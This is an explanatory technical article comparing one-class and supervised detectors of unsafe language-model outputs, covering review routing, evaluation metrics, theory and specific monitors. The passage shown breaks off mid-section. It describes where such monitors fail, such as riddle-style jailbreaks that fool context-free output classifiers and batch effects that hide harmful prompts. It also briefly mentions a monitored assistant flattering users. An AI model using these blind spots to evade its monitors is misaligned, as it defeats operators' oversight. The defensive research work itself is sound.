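# One-class anomaly detectors and supervised classifiers for flagging unsafe model outputs, and the cost of sending doubtful cases to review

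## The two kinds of detector and the option of not deciding

Companies that deploy a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, rarely rely on its training alone to keep its answers safe. They add a detector, a second system that reads the text passing between the model and its users and scores how likely each text is to be unsafe. Text is unsafe if the operator's policy forbids it, such as a recipe for a poison or encouragement to self-harm. Engineers also call detectors guardrails, guards or monitors.

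A supervised classifier learns from texts labelled safe or unsafe, while a one-class detector learns from safe texts alone and flags whatever differs from them. The supervised classifier has direct examples of harm, but only of harms that somebody has collected and labelled, and that collection is never complete. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) lists what it can miss: new jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training), harmful behaviour that nobody had labelled, and inputs from fields the model was not trained on. These gaps raise the question of whether a detector fitted to safe text can do as well, and whether the answer changes if the detector can leave a case undecided and send it to a person or a stronger model.

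### Between the model and the user

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails, describes the detector as an extra checkpoint. An input detector checks the user's prompt before the model receives it. An output detector checks the response before the user sees it, and if the verdict is "block", the user sees a stock apology instead. Some detectors work instead on the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

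Chatbots usually show an answer as they write it, so an output detector that waits for the complete response either delays the answer or flags it after the user has read the harmful part. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report, describes an openly released output detector that avoids both problems by scoring the response again at every token (a word or piece of a word) and stopping it once the evidence of harm is strong enough. However, this means scoring incomplete responses, and a sentence that begins with how to synthesise a compound may continue as a procedure, a textbook overview or a refusal.

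In Lenin and colleagues' design, the detector only produces a score, and the application determines how to act on it. The application can cut the answer off, replace the rest with something harmless, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer.

### Prompts, responses and conversations

Detectors of prompts and detectors of responses often use the same methods. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) treats prompt and response as one sequence, with the two tasks differing only in which part the detector classifies. *FlexGuard* (2026), a detector that gives numeric risk scores, switches from one task to the other by replacing the word "Assistant" with "User" in its instructions.

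However, a prompt and its response can differ in whether they are harmful. A request for arson techniques is harmful, as Lenin and colleagues note, but a response that declines it, or explains how fire investigators work, is safe. An innocent question about the toxicity of a pesticide can draw a response that, several paragraphs in, gives a synthesis route. An input detector cannot catch the pesticide answer, and it gets credit for stopping the arson request even where the model would have refused. Detecting attack prompts is therefore different from preventing harmful outputs. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) study detectors of jailbreak prompts and claim only that their detection rates show how well attack prompts are found. They limit the claim because they checked the labels of two benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, by hand and found that the labels did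 not reliably track actionable harm.

A response is also hard to judge without its prompt. "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmless after a question about bread but not after one about nerve gas, so the detector of Lenin and colleagues reads the prompt as context and scores only the response. Attackers exploit detectors that lack this context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a chemistry question posed as a riddle about "winter's breath", whose answer looks like harmless imagery when read alone. The paper's remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and response together. Some detectors take in the whole conversation, because a user can spread a request over many turns that each look acceptable. Good results at one of these levels are therefore weak evidence of performance at another.

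### What each detector learns from

A supervised classifier needs two collections of text, and for LLM traffic they are large. WildGuard is a guard model, an LLM fine-tuned as a supervised classifier. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), its training set holds 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs, with labels across 13 categories of risk. A linear probe is a much smaller supervised classifier that computes a weighted sum of the watched model's activations.

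A one-class detector needs only a safe reference set. Chen and colleagues define the task as follows: given safe examples x₁, …, xₙ from a distribution P, construct a function s(x) that takes large values on inputs atypical under P. Because the function is constructed without unsafe examples, the score is not biased towards any particular category of harm. Methods measure atypicality in different ways, for instance by distance from the safe examples or by the error in reconstructing a text's activations.

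One-class classification is older than LLMs. In their survey *One-Class Classification*, Khan and Madden (2013) give the example of monitoring a machine, where readings from normal running are plentiful but most of the possible faults have never happened, and waiting for them is expensive and perhaps dangerous. They also point out that a classifier trained on fruits and vegetables will label a cat as one or the other, because it has no other label to assign. The survey includes some methods that also use a few poorly sampled outliers or a large amount of unlabelled data, but the strict form of one-class classification uses only examples of the known class.

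Suppose a company runs a chatbot for household advice. Its one-class detector is trained on a safe reference set of thousands of ordinary answers about cleaning, cooking and small repairs. Its supervised classifier is trained on the same answers plus labelled examples of dangerous mixtures, weapons and hate speech. If the chatbot advises a user to scrub the bath with bleach and ammonia together, which gives off toxic gas, the supervised classifier catches it because its unsafe examples included dangerous mixtures. The one-class detector probably lets it through, since the answer resembles ordinary cleaning tips in subject, tone and length. Now suppose the chatbot explains how to charge the user's heating to a neighbour's electricity meter. Nothing in the labelled unsafe data resembles this answer, so the supervised classifier may well score it as safe. The one-class detector flags it because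 nothing in the safe reference set resembles it either.

The one-class detector would flag a harmless answer in Latin verse for the same reason. Both the meter trick and the verse are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the detector's training data, and the score does not show which one is harmful.

How well a one-class detector works therefore depends heavily on how often unsafe text is also unusual. *Trust The Typical* (2026), which proposes a detector built on safe examples, argues that jailbreaks and similar attacks are out-of-distribution by definition, because they have to deviate from natural language. This is plausible for a prompt that ends in gibberish, but less so for one in fluent prose. The claim is also about prompts, and the approach is less promising for responses. Lenin and colleagues point out that harmful and harmless answers about weapons, malware or drugs share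 topics and vocabulary, and differ in how specific and usable the instructions are. If the safe reference set covers such topics, as it must for a general chatbot, a harmful answer can closely resemble the examples in it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Both kinds of detector give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of unsafe texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

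Operators usually start from the false alarms they can afford. In the procedure that Tehabsim and colleagues formalise, the operator picks a budget α, scores a collection of harmless texts, and sets the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 1,000 harmless texts and a budget of 5%, the threshold sits just under the fifty highest scores. The procedure needs no unsafe text, which suits a one-class detector well. Recall is another matter. Khan and Madden stress that without examples of the missing class nobody can estimate how much of it the detector will accept. A team can thus build a one-class detector and set its threshold on safe text alone, but it still needs some unsafe text to find out whether the detector works. (Readers who go to that literature should know that its signs are reversed: Khan and Madden call the known class "positive", so their false positive is an outlier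 that the classifier accepts, which in safety work is a missed unsafe text.)

The table gives invented counts for two detectors, A and B, on the same 1,000 safe and 100 unsafe responses. To keep the arithmetic short, the table groups the scores into four bands, and A and B have the same number of safe responses in any given band.

| Score band | Safe responses (A and B alike) | Unsafe responses, detector A | Unsafe responses, detector B |
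|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 75 | 30 |
| High | 150 | 10 | 65 |
| Middle | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| Lowest | 600 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The most common summary of such a table is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a more intuitive reading of it. Carried over to text, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores above a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half:

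AUROC = P(unsafe score > safe score) + ½ P(unsafe score = safe score)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The table has 100 unsafe and 1,000 safe responses, which makes 100,000 pairs. Each unsafe response in the highest band ranks above 950 safe ones and ties with 50. A tie counts as half, so the response scores 975. Unsafe responses in the bands below score 875, 700 and 300. Detector A's total is therefore 75 × 975 + 10 × 875 + 10 × 700 + 5 × 300 = 90,375, an AUROC of 0.904. Detector B's total is 89,625, an AUROC of 0.896. Both round to 0.90.

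If the operator allows false alarms on 5% of safe texts, the threshold falls at the bottom of the highest band. Detector A then catches 75 of the 100 unsafe responses and detector B catches 30. This measure is called TPR at 5% FPR. The AUROC doesn't show this gap because it averages over every threshold, including ones no operator would choose, where the detector would flag a third or half of all harmless traffic. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that real deployments often need a false positive rate below 1%, so they report recall at that level.

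A third measure, FPR@95, is the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to flag 95% of unsafe texts. Chegini and colleagues note that it is standard in research on out-of-distribution detection. To catch 95 unsafe responses, detector A has to flag its three upper bands, which also contain 400 safe responses, or 40%. Detector B has to flag only two bands, which contain 200 safe responses, or 20%. B is now the better detector because it never puts an unsafe response at the bottom, though it rarely puts one at the very top. A scores most unsafe responses high but a few very low. Which detector an operator should prefer depends on whether false alarms or misses do more harm.

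None of these measures depends on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is unsafe, because each treats safe and unsafe texts as separate groups. But the base rate strongly affects precision, the share of the operator's flagged texts that are unsafe. In the table, about 9% of responses are unsafe. Suppose that in real traffic only one in a thousand is, and that detector A screens a million responses at 5% FPR. It flags 750 of the 1,000 unsafe responses and 49,950 safe ones, so its precision is about 1.5%. F1, a popular score for guard models that combines precision and recall at one threshold, also depends on the base rate, so it is higher on a test set with a large share of unsafe examples than it would be in real traffic.

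### Abstention

A detector can also abstain, giving no verdict and sending the case to a person or a stronger model. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of research going back to 1970, describes such a system as a predictor and a rejector, which decides whether the prediction stands. In the simplest version, the operator sets two thresholds on one score, blocks what scores above the upper one, releases what scores below the lower one, and sends the rest to review. The review rate, or abstention rate, is the share of all traffic on which the detector gives no verdict. If detector B blocks its highest band, releases its lowest and abstains on the two between, it sends 350 safe and 70 unsafe responses to review. That is 420 out of 1,100, a review rate of 38%. Abstaining on a wider range of scores leaves fewer errors among the automatic decisions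 but makes more work for the reviewers, who take time and make mistakes of their own.

Abstention is easy to confuse with a chatbot's refusal, which is a response saying that the chatbot cannot help. The detector scores that text like any other, normally as safe. Lenin and colleagues label each training response as complied, refused or mixed, and label its safety separately, since a response can open with an apology and then give the procedure anyway. WildGuard and *GLiGuard* (2026), another guard model, also treat detecting refusals as a separate task. The papers' terminology adds to the confusion. Cunningham and colleagues use "refusal rate" for the share of traffic that their safeguards refuse, while in the literature on the reject option "to reject" a text means to give no verdict on it, not to block it.

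Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. Ambiguity rejection applies when a text lies near the boundary between safe and unsafe. For example, a list of overdose thresholds may help a nurse or endanger someone in crisis, and the text alone may not show which. More training data may not fix this, because the two classes may overlap in everything the detector can measure. Novelty rejection applies when a text is unlike anything in the training data, as the Latin verse was. Such texts appear because no training set covers everything, traffic drifts over time, and some people construct inputs to mislead the detector.

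The two kinds of detector suit different reasons for not deciding. A supervised classifier typically estimates the probability of the label given the text. A probability near one half marks an ambiguous case, but the probability doesn't show whether the training data held anything similar, so the classifier can be confident about an input unlike anything it was trained on. A one-class detector models only how common a text is, so it can be used to reject novel texts but can't directly detect ambiguous ones. A joint model of texts and labels would support both uses, though Hendrickx and colleagues warn that such models are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as language.

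A one-class detector can flag a text or abstain on it only because the text is unusual. An operator who sets two thresholds on its score blocks the very unusual texts and sends the moderately unusual ones to review. A supervised classifier can instead rely on a separate one-class model to decide when to abstain. In this design, which Hendrickx and colleagues call a separated rejector, the one-class model screens each case first and passes on only those that resemble the classifier's training data. It has to learn from the whole training set, including the unsafe texts, so the cases it holds back resemble neither the known harms nor the safe texts.

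## What statistical theory predicts

For any fixed false positive rate there is a best possible detector, and the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, identifies it. Write p₀(x) for the density of safe text at x, meaning roughly how common texts like x are among safe ones, and p₁(x) for the density of unsafe text. Among all tests whose false positive rate is at most α, the one with the highest recall flags x when

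p₁(x) / p₀(x) > t

where t is the threshold that brings the false positive rate to α. The quantity on the left is the likelihood ratio.

Flagging a kind of text adds p₀ to the false-alarm rate and p₁ to recall, so the best test under a limit on false alarms starts with the kinds that have the highest ratio of p₁ to p₀. Suppose a system drafts e-mails, and its unsafe drafts are mostly phishing, messages that pose as a bank or an employer to obtain passwords. The shares in the table are invented.

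| Kind of draft | Share of safe drafts | Share of unsafe drafts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| Legal letters | 2% | 4% | 2 |
| Drafts in Welsh | 2% | 6% | 3 |
| Account notices | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| Everything else | 90% | 30% | 0.33 |

If the operator accepts false alarms on 5% of safe drafts, the likelihood-ratio test flags only account notices and catches 60% of the unsafe drafts. A one-class detector can use only the second column, so it flags the rarest kinds of draft: verse, legal letters and drafts in Welsh. Together these also make up 5% of safe drafts, but only 10% of the unsafe ones.

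A supervised classifier approximates the likelihood-ratio test. It estimates the probability that a text is unsafe, which by Bayes' rule equals πr / (πr + 1 − π), where r is the likelihood ratio and π is the share of unsafe texts in the training data. This probability rises whenever r rises, so the two rank texts in the same order. An unrealistic share of unsafe examples in training therefore moves the threshold but does not change the ideal ranking. How close a real classifier comes to that ranking depends on how many labels it has and on whether it is flexible enough to express the ratio.

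### What a one-class detector assumes about harm

A one-class detector flags x when p₀(x) falls below some level λ, or equivalently when 1/p₀(x) exceeds 1/λ. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, note that this is the likelihood-ratio test for an unsafe density that is constant wherever safe text occurs. For example, if each row of the table held 20% of the unsafe drafts, flagging the three rarest kinds would catch 60% of them, while flagging account notices would catch only 20%. So a detector built without unsafe examples still depends on an assumption about unsafe text. It also suits other unsafe distributions whose likelihood ratio ranks texts in the same order as rarity does. But Blanchard and colleagues warn that such detectors can perform arbitrarily poorly when the unsafe density is far from constant and overlaps heavily with the safe one.

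Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, had already made the assumption explicit. They measure the density h of normal data relative to a known reference distribution μ, and they call x anomalous when h(x) ≤ ρ. The choice of μ is therefore part of the definition of an anomaly. They also prove that finding the region where h exceeds ρ is the same problem as telling normal data apart from samples of μ. Suppose a fraction s = 1/(1 + ρ) of the examples are normal data and the rest come from μ. The probability that an example at x is normal is then

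s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

and it exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. In this sense a one-class detector is a supervised classifier whose unsafe examples come from μ instead of from real harm.

Engineers often adopt a μ without deliberately choosing one. Steinwart and colleagues note that Gaussian mixtures, Parzen windows and nearest-neighbour density estimates all implicitly use a uniform μ. Khan and Madden describe a related problem with the one-class support vector machine, a popular method that draws a boundary between the data and the origin of the coordinate system, so that the origin becomes a guess about where anomalies lie.

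What counts as uniform also depends on how the system turns text into numbers. A non-linear change of representation multiplies the density by a factor that varies from text to text, so it can change which texts count as rare. The likelihood ratio stays the same, because the factor appears in both p₁ and p₀ and cancels.

### A worked example in 1 and 100 dimensions

Suppose that every coordinate of safe text independently follows a standard normal distribution, and that unsafe text has the same distribution except that its centre is moved 3 units along the first coordinate, x₁. The likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe text is then exp(3x₁ − 4.5). The other coordinates cancel, so the best test compares x₁ with a threshold, however many dimensions there are. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of safe text. Unsafe values of x₁ centre on 3, so recall is the probability that a standard normal variable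 exceeds 1.645 − 3 = −1.355, which is 91.2%.

A detector that thresholds the safe density has to flag texts by their distance from the safe mean, because all points at the same distance have the same density. In one dimension it splits its 5% between two tails and flags x when |x| > 1.960. Its recall is

P(Z > −1.040) + P(Z < −4.960) ≈ 85.1%

and nearly all of this comes from the first term. The detector loses about six percentage points by guarding a side where almost no unsafe text lies.

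In 100 dimensions the squared distance is a sum of 100 squared coordinates. For safe text it follows a chi-squared distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation √200 ≈ 14.1, so a threshold that flags 5% of safe text is 124.3. For unsafe text, the shift raises the mean by 3² = 9 to 109 and the standard deviation to √236 ≈ 15.4. The threshold is (124.3 − 109)/15.4 ≈ 1.0 standard deviations above the unsafe mean, so recall is about 16%. A shift of three standard deviations in one coordinate moves the mean squared distance by only 9/14.1 ≈ 0.64 standard deviations, because the other 99 coordinates add noise and no information.

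| Dimensions | Recall of the best supervised test at 5% FPR | Recall of the distance test at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85% |
| 10 | 91% | 49% |
| 100 | 91% | 16% |
| 1,024 | 91% | 7% |

Real text has some of this geometry. *Trust The Typical* measures how far 10,000 safe texts lie from their mean in a representation with 1,024 dimensions, and the distances closely follow the distribution that the normal model predicts. The texts form a thin shell around the mean, with almost none close to it. However, the 7% in the table is not a forecast for real text, because harm may shift a text by more than 3 units and safe text varies much more in some directions than in others. A detector that rescales each direction by its safe variance can detect a small shift in a direction where safe text hardly varies. Rescaling helped considerably in the paper's comparison on toxic text, but it changes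 nothing in the worked example, where every direction varies equally.

The distance test would be the best available if the shift were equally likely to point in any direction, because the likelihood ratio averaged over all directions rises with distance. But the test doesn't use the direction of the harm, and a few labels supply much of that information. A classifier could, for example, use the average of ten labelled unsafe texts as its direction. In 100 dimensions, this average has a component of about 3 along the true direction and noise of length about √(99/10) ≈ 3.1 perpendicular to it. The cosine of the angle between the average and the true direction is then about 0.69, and recall is P(Z > 1.645 − 3 × 0.69), or about 66%.

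### When the harm is not the one in the labels

The supervised test catches 91% of unsafe text because that text comes from the same distribution as its labeled examples. If the test has learned to use only the first coordinate and a new kind of harm moves text 3 units along the second, it catches 5% of the new texts, the same as its false positive rate, because they look like safe texts on the first coordinate. The distance test still catches 16% in 100 dimensions, because its recall depends only on the length of the shift. In one dimension, if the new harm moves scores down by 3 instead of up, the supervised test catches fewer than two in a million of the new texts and the distance test still catches 85%.

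A new harm may also be partly related to the old ones. If its direction makes an angle θ with the direction the classifier has learned, the classifier's recall is P(Z > 1.645 − 3 cos θ). In 100 dimensions this stays above the one-class distance test's 16% until the angle reaches about 78 degrees, so the classifier can lose most of its recall on a new harm and still beat the distance test. In 10 dimensions, where the distance test is stronger, the classifier does better only up to about 57 degrees. But two random directions in 100 dimensions usually lie within 12 degrees of perpendicular, so the distance test would normally have the higher recall on a harm unrelated to the known ones, even if that recall is poor.

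Both kinds of detector perform worse when harmless traffic changes, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but only the supervised classifier relies on unsafe text continuing to resemble the labelled examples it was trained on.

Blanchard and colleagues offer a way to adapt to new harm without labelling it, by using live traffic. If a share π of live traffic is unsafe, its density is (1 − π)p₀ + πp₁. Dividing by p₀ gives

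(1 − π) + π · p₁(x)/p₀(x)

which rises with the likelihood ratio. The best test for telling live traffic from the safe reference set is therefore also the best test for telling unsafe text from safe text. This works even where safe text is common, because a cluster of unsafe texts there makes live traffic denser than safe text alone would.

The method's recall guarantee weakens when harm is rare. The error bound of Blanchard and colleagues contains the factor 1/π, where π is the base rate of harm. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a small error in separating traffic from the reference set can therefore reduce recall by a thousand times that amount. The derivation also assumes that the safe part of live traffic matches the safe reference set. If safe traffic changed, the classifier would learn to flag the new harmless text as well.

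### Local sparsity and what it guarantees

LLM activations have thousands of dimensions, so the worked example suggests that one-class detection should fail on them. Chen and colleagues argue that the relevant number of dimensions is far smaller. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each activation is a combination of a few concept vectors from a large set. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, approximately recovers these concepts. Their experiments typically use activations with 4,096 dimensions and autoencoders with 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for any one text.

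Local sparsity is a stronger property. It means that nearby texts mostly share their active features, so the features active anywhere in a neighbourhood together make up a small part of the 16,384. As evidence, Chen and colleagues count the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to cover 90% of the variance in safe text. For the model LLaMA3-8B, the count is 72 in the full feature space, while the median within a single cluster, computed on that cluster's most frequent features, is 22.

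Their Theorem 1 concerns FREQMASK-KM, a detector that groups safe texts into clusters, keeps the features that are active most often, and scores a text by its distance from the nearest cluster centre on those features. The theorem compares the detector fitted to n safe texts with an ideal version fitted to unlimited safe text, at the same threshold. In slightly simplified notation, with probability at least 1 − δ,

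P₀(the two detectors disagree) ≤ η + L·ε

ε = c + √(2s / (n·w)) · (v + B·√(2 ln(4K/δ)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P₀ | Probability over new safe texts |
| η | Share of new safe texts that the fitted clustering puts in a different cluster from the ideal one |
| L | How tightly safe scores crowd around the threshold; the tighter they crowd, the more verdicts a small score error can flip |
| c | Error in the cluster centres that comes from drawing the clusters imperfectly |
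| s | Largest number of kept features that vary within any one cluster |
| n, w | Number of safe texts, and the share of safe text in the smallest cluster |
| v, B | Bounds on the root-mean-square distance and the maximum distance of safe texts from their own centre, on the kept features |
| K, δ | Number of clusters, and the accepted chance that the bound fails |

Local sparsity matters because the finite-sample error grows with the square root of s, which can be a few dozen, rather than with the square root of the full 16,384. The error is also inversely proportional to the square root of n, so using four times as many safe texts halves it.

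The theorem also has two conditions on the amount of data. The expected size of the smallest cluster, n·w, must be at least 8 ln(4K/δ), or about 72 texts with 100 clusters and δ = 0.05. The total number of safe texts, n, must be at least 8 ln(4d/δ)/γ², where d is the number of features and γ is the difference in frequency between the last feature kept and the first one dropped. With 16,384 features and the same δ, a gap of five percentage points requires about 45,000 safe texts, and a gap of one point requires about 1.1 million. Doubling the number of features adds only 5% to these figures. Chen and colleagues had about 206,000 safe examples per model, and they acknowledge that identifying the right features can take a lot of data when the gap is small.

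The theorem establishes that the part of the bound due to choosing the features grows only logarithmically with the number of dimensions. The paper's introduction claims this for the whole bound, but the errors η and c may also grow with the dimension, because the clustering takes place in the full feature space and the theorem does not limit either error. The proof also assumes that the autoencoder and the detector learn from separate safe data, but in the experiments they shared one pool.

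The left side of the bound depends only on safe text. Chen and colleagues say that local sparsity cannot show whether the geometry of safe text keeps the information needed to separate safe from unsafe. In the worked example, the distance test used the exact safe distribution, so it had no estimation error, but its recall in 100 dimensions was still 16%. More safe data brings a detector closer to its ideal version, but even the ideal version can miss unsafe text near a cluster centre.

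Chen and colleagues construct a case in which discarding features fixes a failing detector. Many weak, irrelevant features obscure a single informative one, and the AUROC of the plain distance score falls towards 0.5 as their number grows. The informative feature is active in every safe text, so the detector keeps it, discards the others, and reaches an AUROC of 1. The same rule would discard the informative feature if safe text rarely activated it.

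### Harmful text in ordinary language

The remaining premise is that harmful text is unusual. The theorems in *Trust The Typical* assume that harmful prompts differ in distribution from safe ones, and show that the paper's measurements respond to the difference. In one theorem, a share α of harmful prompts falls outside the region that safe prompts occupy, so the expected share inside it is 1 − α. If α is 10%, a researcher with enough prompts could show that the harmful collection differs from the safe one. But a detector has to judge each prompt as it arrives, and nine in ten harmful prompts would lie among the safe ones.

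The paper's argument that attacks have to depart from natural language also applies only to text designed to get past a model's training. A dangerous request and the model's answer to it can both be in plain language. Some harmful text even depends on looking typical, such as a phishing email that works because it resembles genuine notices.

Measurements inside models also count against the strong form of the premise. Chen and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of each model's response. Within a cluster, safe and unsafe texts activated almost the same features, but to different degrees. Among the kept features that were usually active in either group, the median share common to both was at least 94% on all six models. Every model also had some clusters in which unsafe texts lay closer to the safe centre than safe texts did, so distance ranked them in the wrong order. Half of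 the unsafe texts fell in only 2 to 9 of the 50 to 200 clusters. The detectors still ranked unsafe text above safe text more often than not, so harmful text tended to be atypical in these tests, with many exceptions.

Harm in ordinary language is harder for a one-class detector to catch than for a supervised classifier. In the e-mail table, account notices are more common among safe drafts than verse or legal letters are, so a detector based on rarity flags them late. Their likelihood ratio is 12, so a supervised classifier flags them first. But if a phishing draft copies a genuine notice word for word and only the sender differs, neither detector can tell the two apart from the text alone. That takes outside information, such as who is sending the message or where a link leads.

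## How safe-only and supervised detectors are built

Every detector needs a representation of each text as a list of numbers and a rule that turns those numbers into a score. The representation often comes from inside a language model. Chen and colleagues, for example, use the last token's activations from a layer in the middle or later part of the network. Each token's activations depend on all the tokens before it, so the last token's activations can carry information about the whole text.

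### Distance from the safe average

The simplest rule treats safe texts as one Gaussian cloud. It needs the mean μ of the safe activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. A new text with activations a then gets the Mahalanobis distance as its score:

D(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The inverse matrix divides the squared deviation in each direction by the safe variance in that direction. Suppose safe texts have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A text 5 units from the mean along the first direction has a rescaled distance of 0.5, and a text 2 units from it along the second has a rescaled distance of 4. Plain distance would rank the first text as farther from the mean. The drawback of rescaling is the size of Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries with 4,096 dimensions. Σ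 also has no inverse unless there are more than 4,096 safe texts.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, apply this distance to whole conversations, using activations from a separate model that reads the conversation. They tried an ordinary pretrained model and a guard model, and the guard model's last-token activations worked best. They suggest that guard training concentrates the difference between safe and unsafe at the last token, because the guard's verdict comes from there. Although μ and Σ come from safe conversations alone, the detector is strictly one-class only with the pretrained model, because the guard model learned from unsafe labels.

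A single Gaussian fits badly when safe traffic has several clusters. If a chatbot answers questions about cooking and about tax, the mean lies between the two groups, and a strange text that falls there gets a low distance. A Gaussian mixture avoids this by giving each cluster its own mean, covariance and weight:

p(a) = w₁N(a; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + w_J N(a; μ_J, Σ_J)

The score is −log p(a), which is high where all J components have low density. Adding components always improves the fit to the training texts, so engineers often choose J with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each added parameter and can be computed from safe text alone.

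### Boundaries around safe text

The one-class support vector machine (SVM), which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in 1999, draws a boundary around safe text without estimating a density. It solves

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ maps each safe text xᵢ into a new space, and the boundary is a flat surface there that separates most of the n texts from the origin. The slack ξᵢ measures how far a text falls on the wrong side. In practice nobody computes φ, because the solution depends only on a similarity function k, often exp(−γ‖x − y‖²). The anomaly score of a new text x is

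s(x) = ρ − Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)

so a text scores high if it resembles few of the safe texts that carry weight. The operator sets ν, which has a convenient meaning: at most a share ν of the training texts lie outside the boundary, and at least a share ν have a non-zero weight αᵢ. The second property makes large reference sets expensive. With 206,000 safe texts and ν = 0.1, every new text requires at least 20,600 comparisons.

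Deep SVDD (support vector data description), published by Lukas Ruff and colleagues in 2018, also learns the representation. It trains a network f to map safe examples close to a fixed point c by minimising the average of ‖f(xᵢ) − c‖² plus a penalty on large weights, and it scores new text by the same squared distance. However, a network could minimise this objective by mapping every input to c, which would make safe and unsafe text score the same. Ruff and colleagues rule out the simplest such solutions, for instance by removing constant terms from the network, but the network can still discard the variation that would reveal harm. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Deep SVDD ranked texts about as well as chance or worse on five of six models.

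### Perplexity under a model of safe conversations

A language model already assigns a probability to every token, so it can serve as a density model for text. Feng and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained LLM to predict entire safe conversations, the user's messages as well as the assistant's. The score of a conversation with tokens x₁, …, x_N is its perplexity:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

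If every token in a 200-token conversation has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If 100 of the tokens have probability 0.1 instead, the perplexity rises to 4.5. If only 10 tokens differ, with probability 0.01, it rises to just 2.4, although each of those tokens is far more surprising than one with probability 0.1.

This averaging explains a pattern Feng and colleagues found in individual conversations. Extreme flattery raises perplexity in many places because the gushing vocabulary runs through the whole answer. In another conversation, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza, and it calls a mortgage calculator. The error is obvious to a reader but takes up few tokens, so it hardly changes the average.

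### T3: neighbours under three encoders

*Trust The Typical* proposes T3, a detector adapted from a method for finding unusual images. T3 uses three public text encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2, and does not use the watched model's activations. Each encoder turns a text into a vector, which T3 scales to length 1. T3 then computes four numbers per encoder to describe the text's position.

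X is the safe reference set of m texts, and Y is a batch of texts to score. B(x; X) is the smallest ball around x that contains its k nearest neighbours in X, and B(y; Y) is the corresponding ball around y with neighbours from Y.

| Feature of a text y | Definition |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if y lies in the ball B(xᵢ; X) of at least one safe text xᵢ, otherwise 0 |
| Density | Number of safe texts xᵢ whose ball B(xᵢ; X) contains y, divided by k·m |
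| Recall | Share of the m safe texts that lie in the ball B(y; Y) |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one safe text lies in B(y; Y), otherwise 0 |

(Recall and precision here are not the performance measures of the same names.)

With three encoders, each text gets twelve numbers. T3 splits the reference set in half so that safe texts can be compared with other safe texts, and fits either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class SVM to the resulting features. A Gaussian in twelve dimensions has 78 distinct covariance entries, compared with over half a million in 1,024 dimensions, so the density model has far fewer parameters to estimate. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, which is finally rescaled to between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking.

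Precision and density depend only on the text and the reference set, but recall and coverage also depend on the other texts in the batch. To see how much this can matter, suppose four safe texts lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, k = 1, and the detector scores a batch at 1.2, 1.9, 8.0 and 8.3. It then scores the text at 8.0 again after the one at 8.3 is removed.

| Text | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
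|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8.0, with 8.3 in the batch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.0, without 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the full batch, the text at 8.0 has a neighbour 0.3 away, so its ball is small and contains no safe text. Without that neighbour, the ball expands to 1.9 and takes in two safe texts. The outlier then has the same coverage as a typical text and a higher recall. A benchmark that supplies hundreds of similar harmful prompts at once gives each one close neighbours, an advantage that a lone harmful prompt in live traffic would lack.

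Recall also depends on batch size. *Trust The Typical* proves that safe text has an expected recall of k/n in a batch of n texts. Expected recall for safe text is therefore 625 times higher in a batch of 32, the size in the paper's test on live generation, than in a batch of 20,000, half of its reference set. Under these definitions, an operator would have to keep the batch size fixed or take the neighbours from a stored collection.

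### FREQMASK-KM and LEARNEDMASK-LORA: sparse features and clusters

Chen and colleagues build their two detectors on the watched model's own activations. Both start with a sparse autoencoder, which turns an activation vector a into features z and then tries to rebuild a from them:

z = E(a) = ReLU(W_E a + b_E), D(z) = W_D z + b_D

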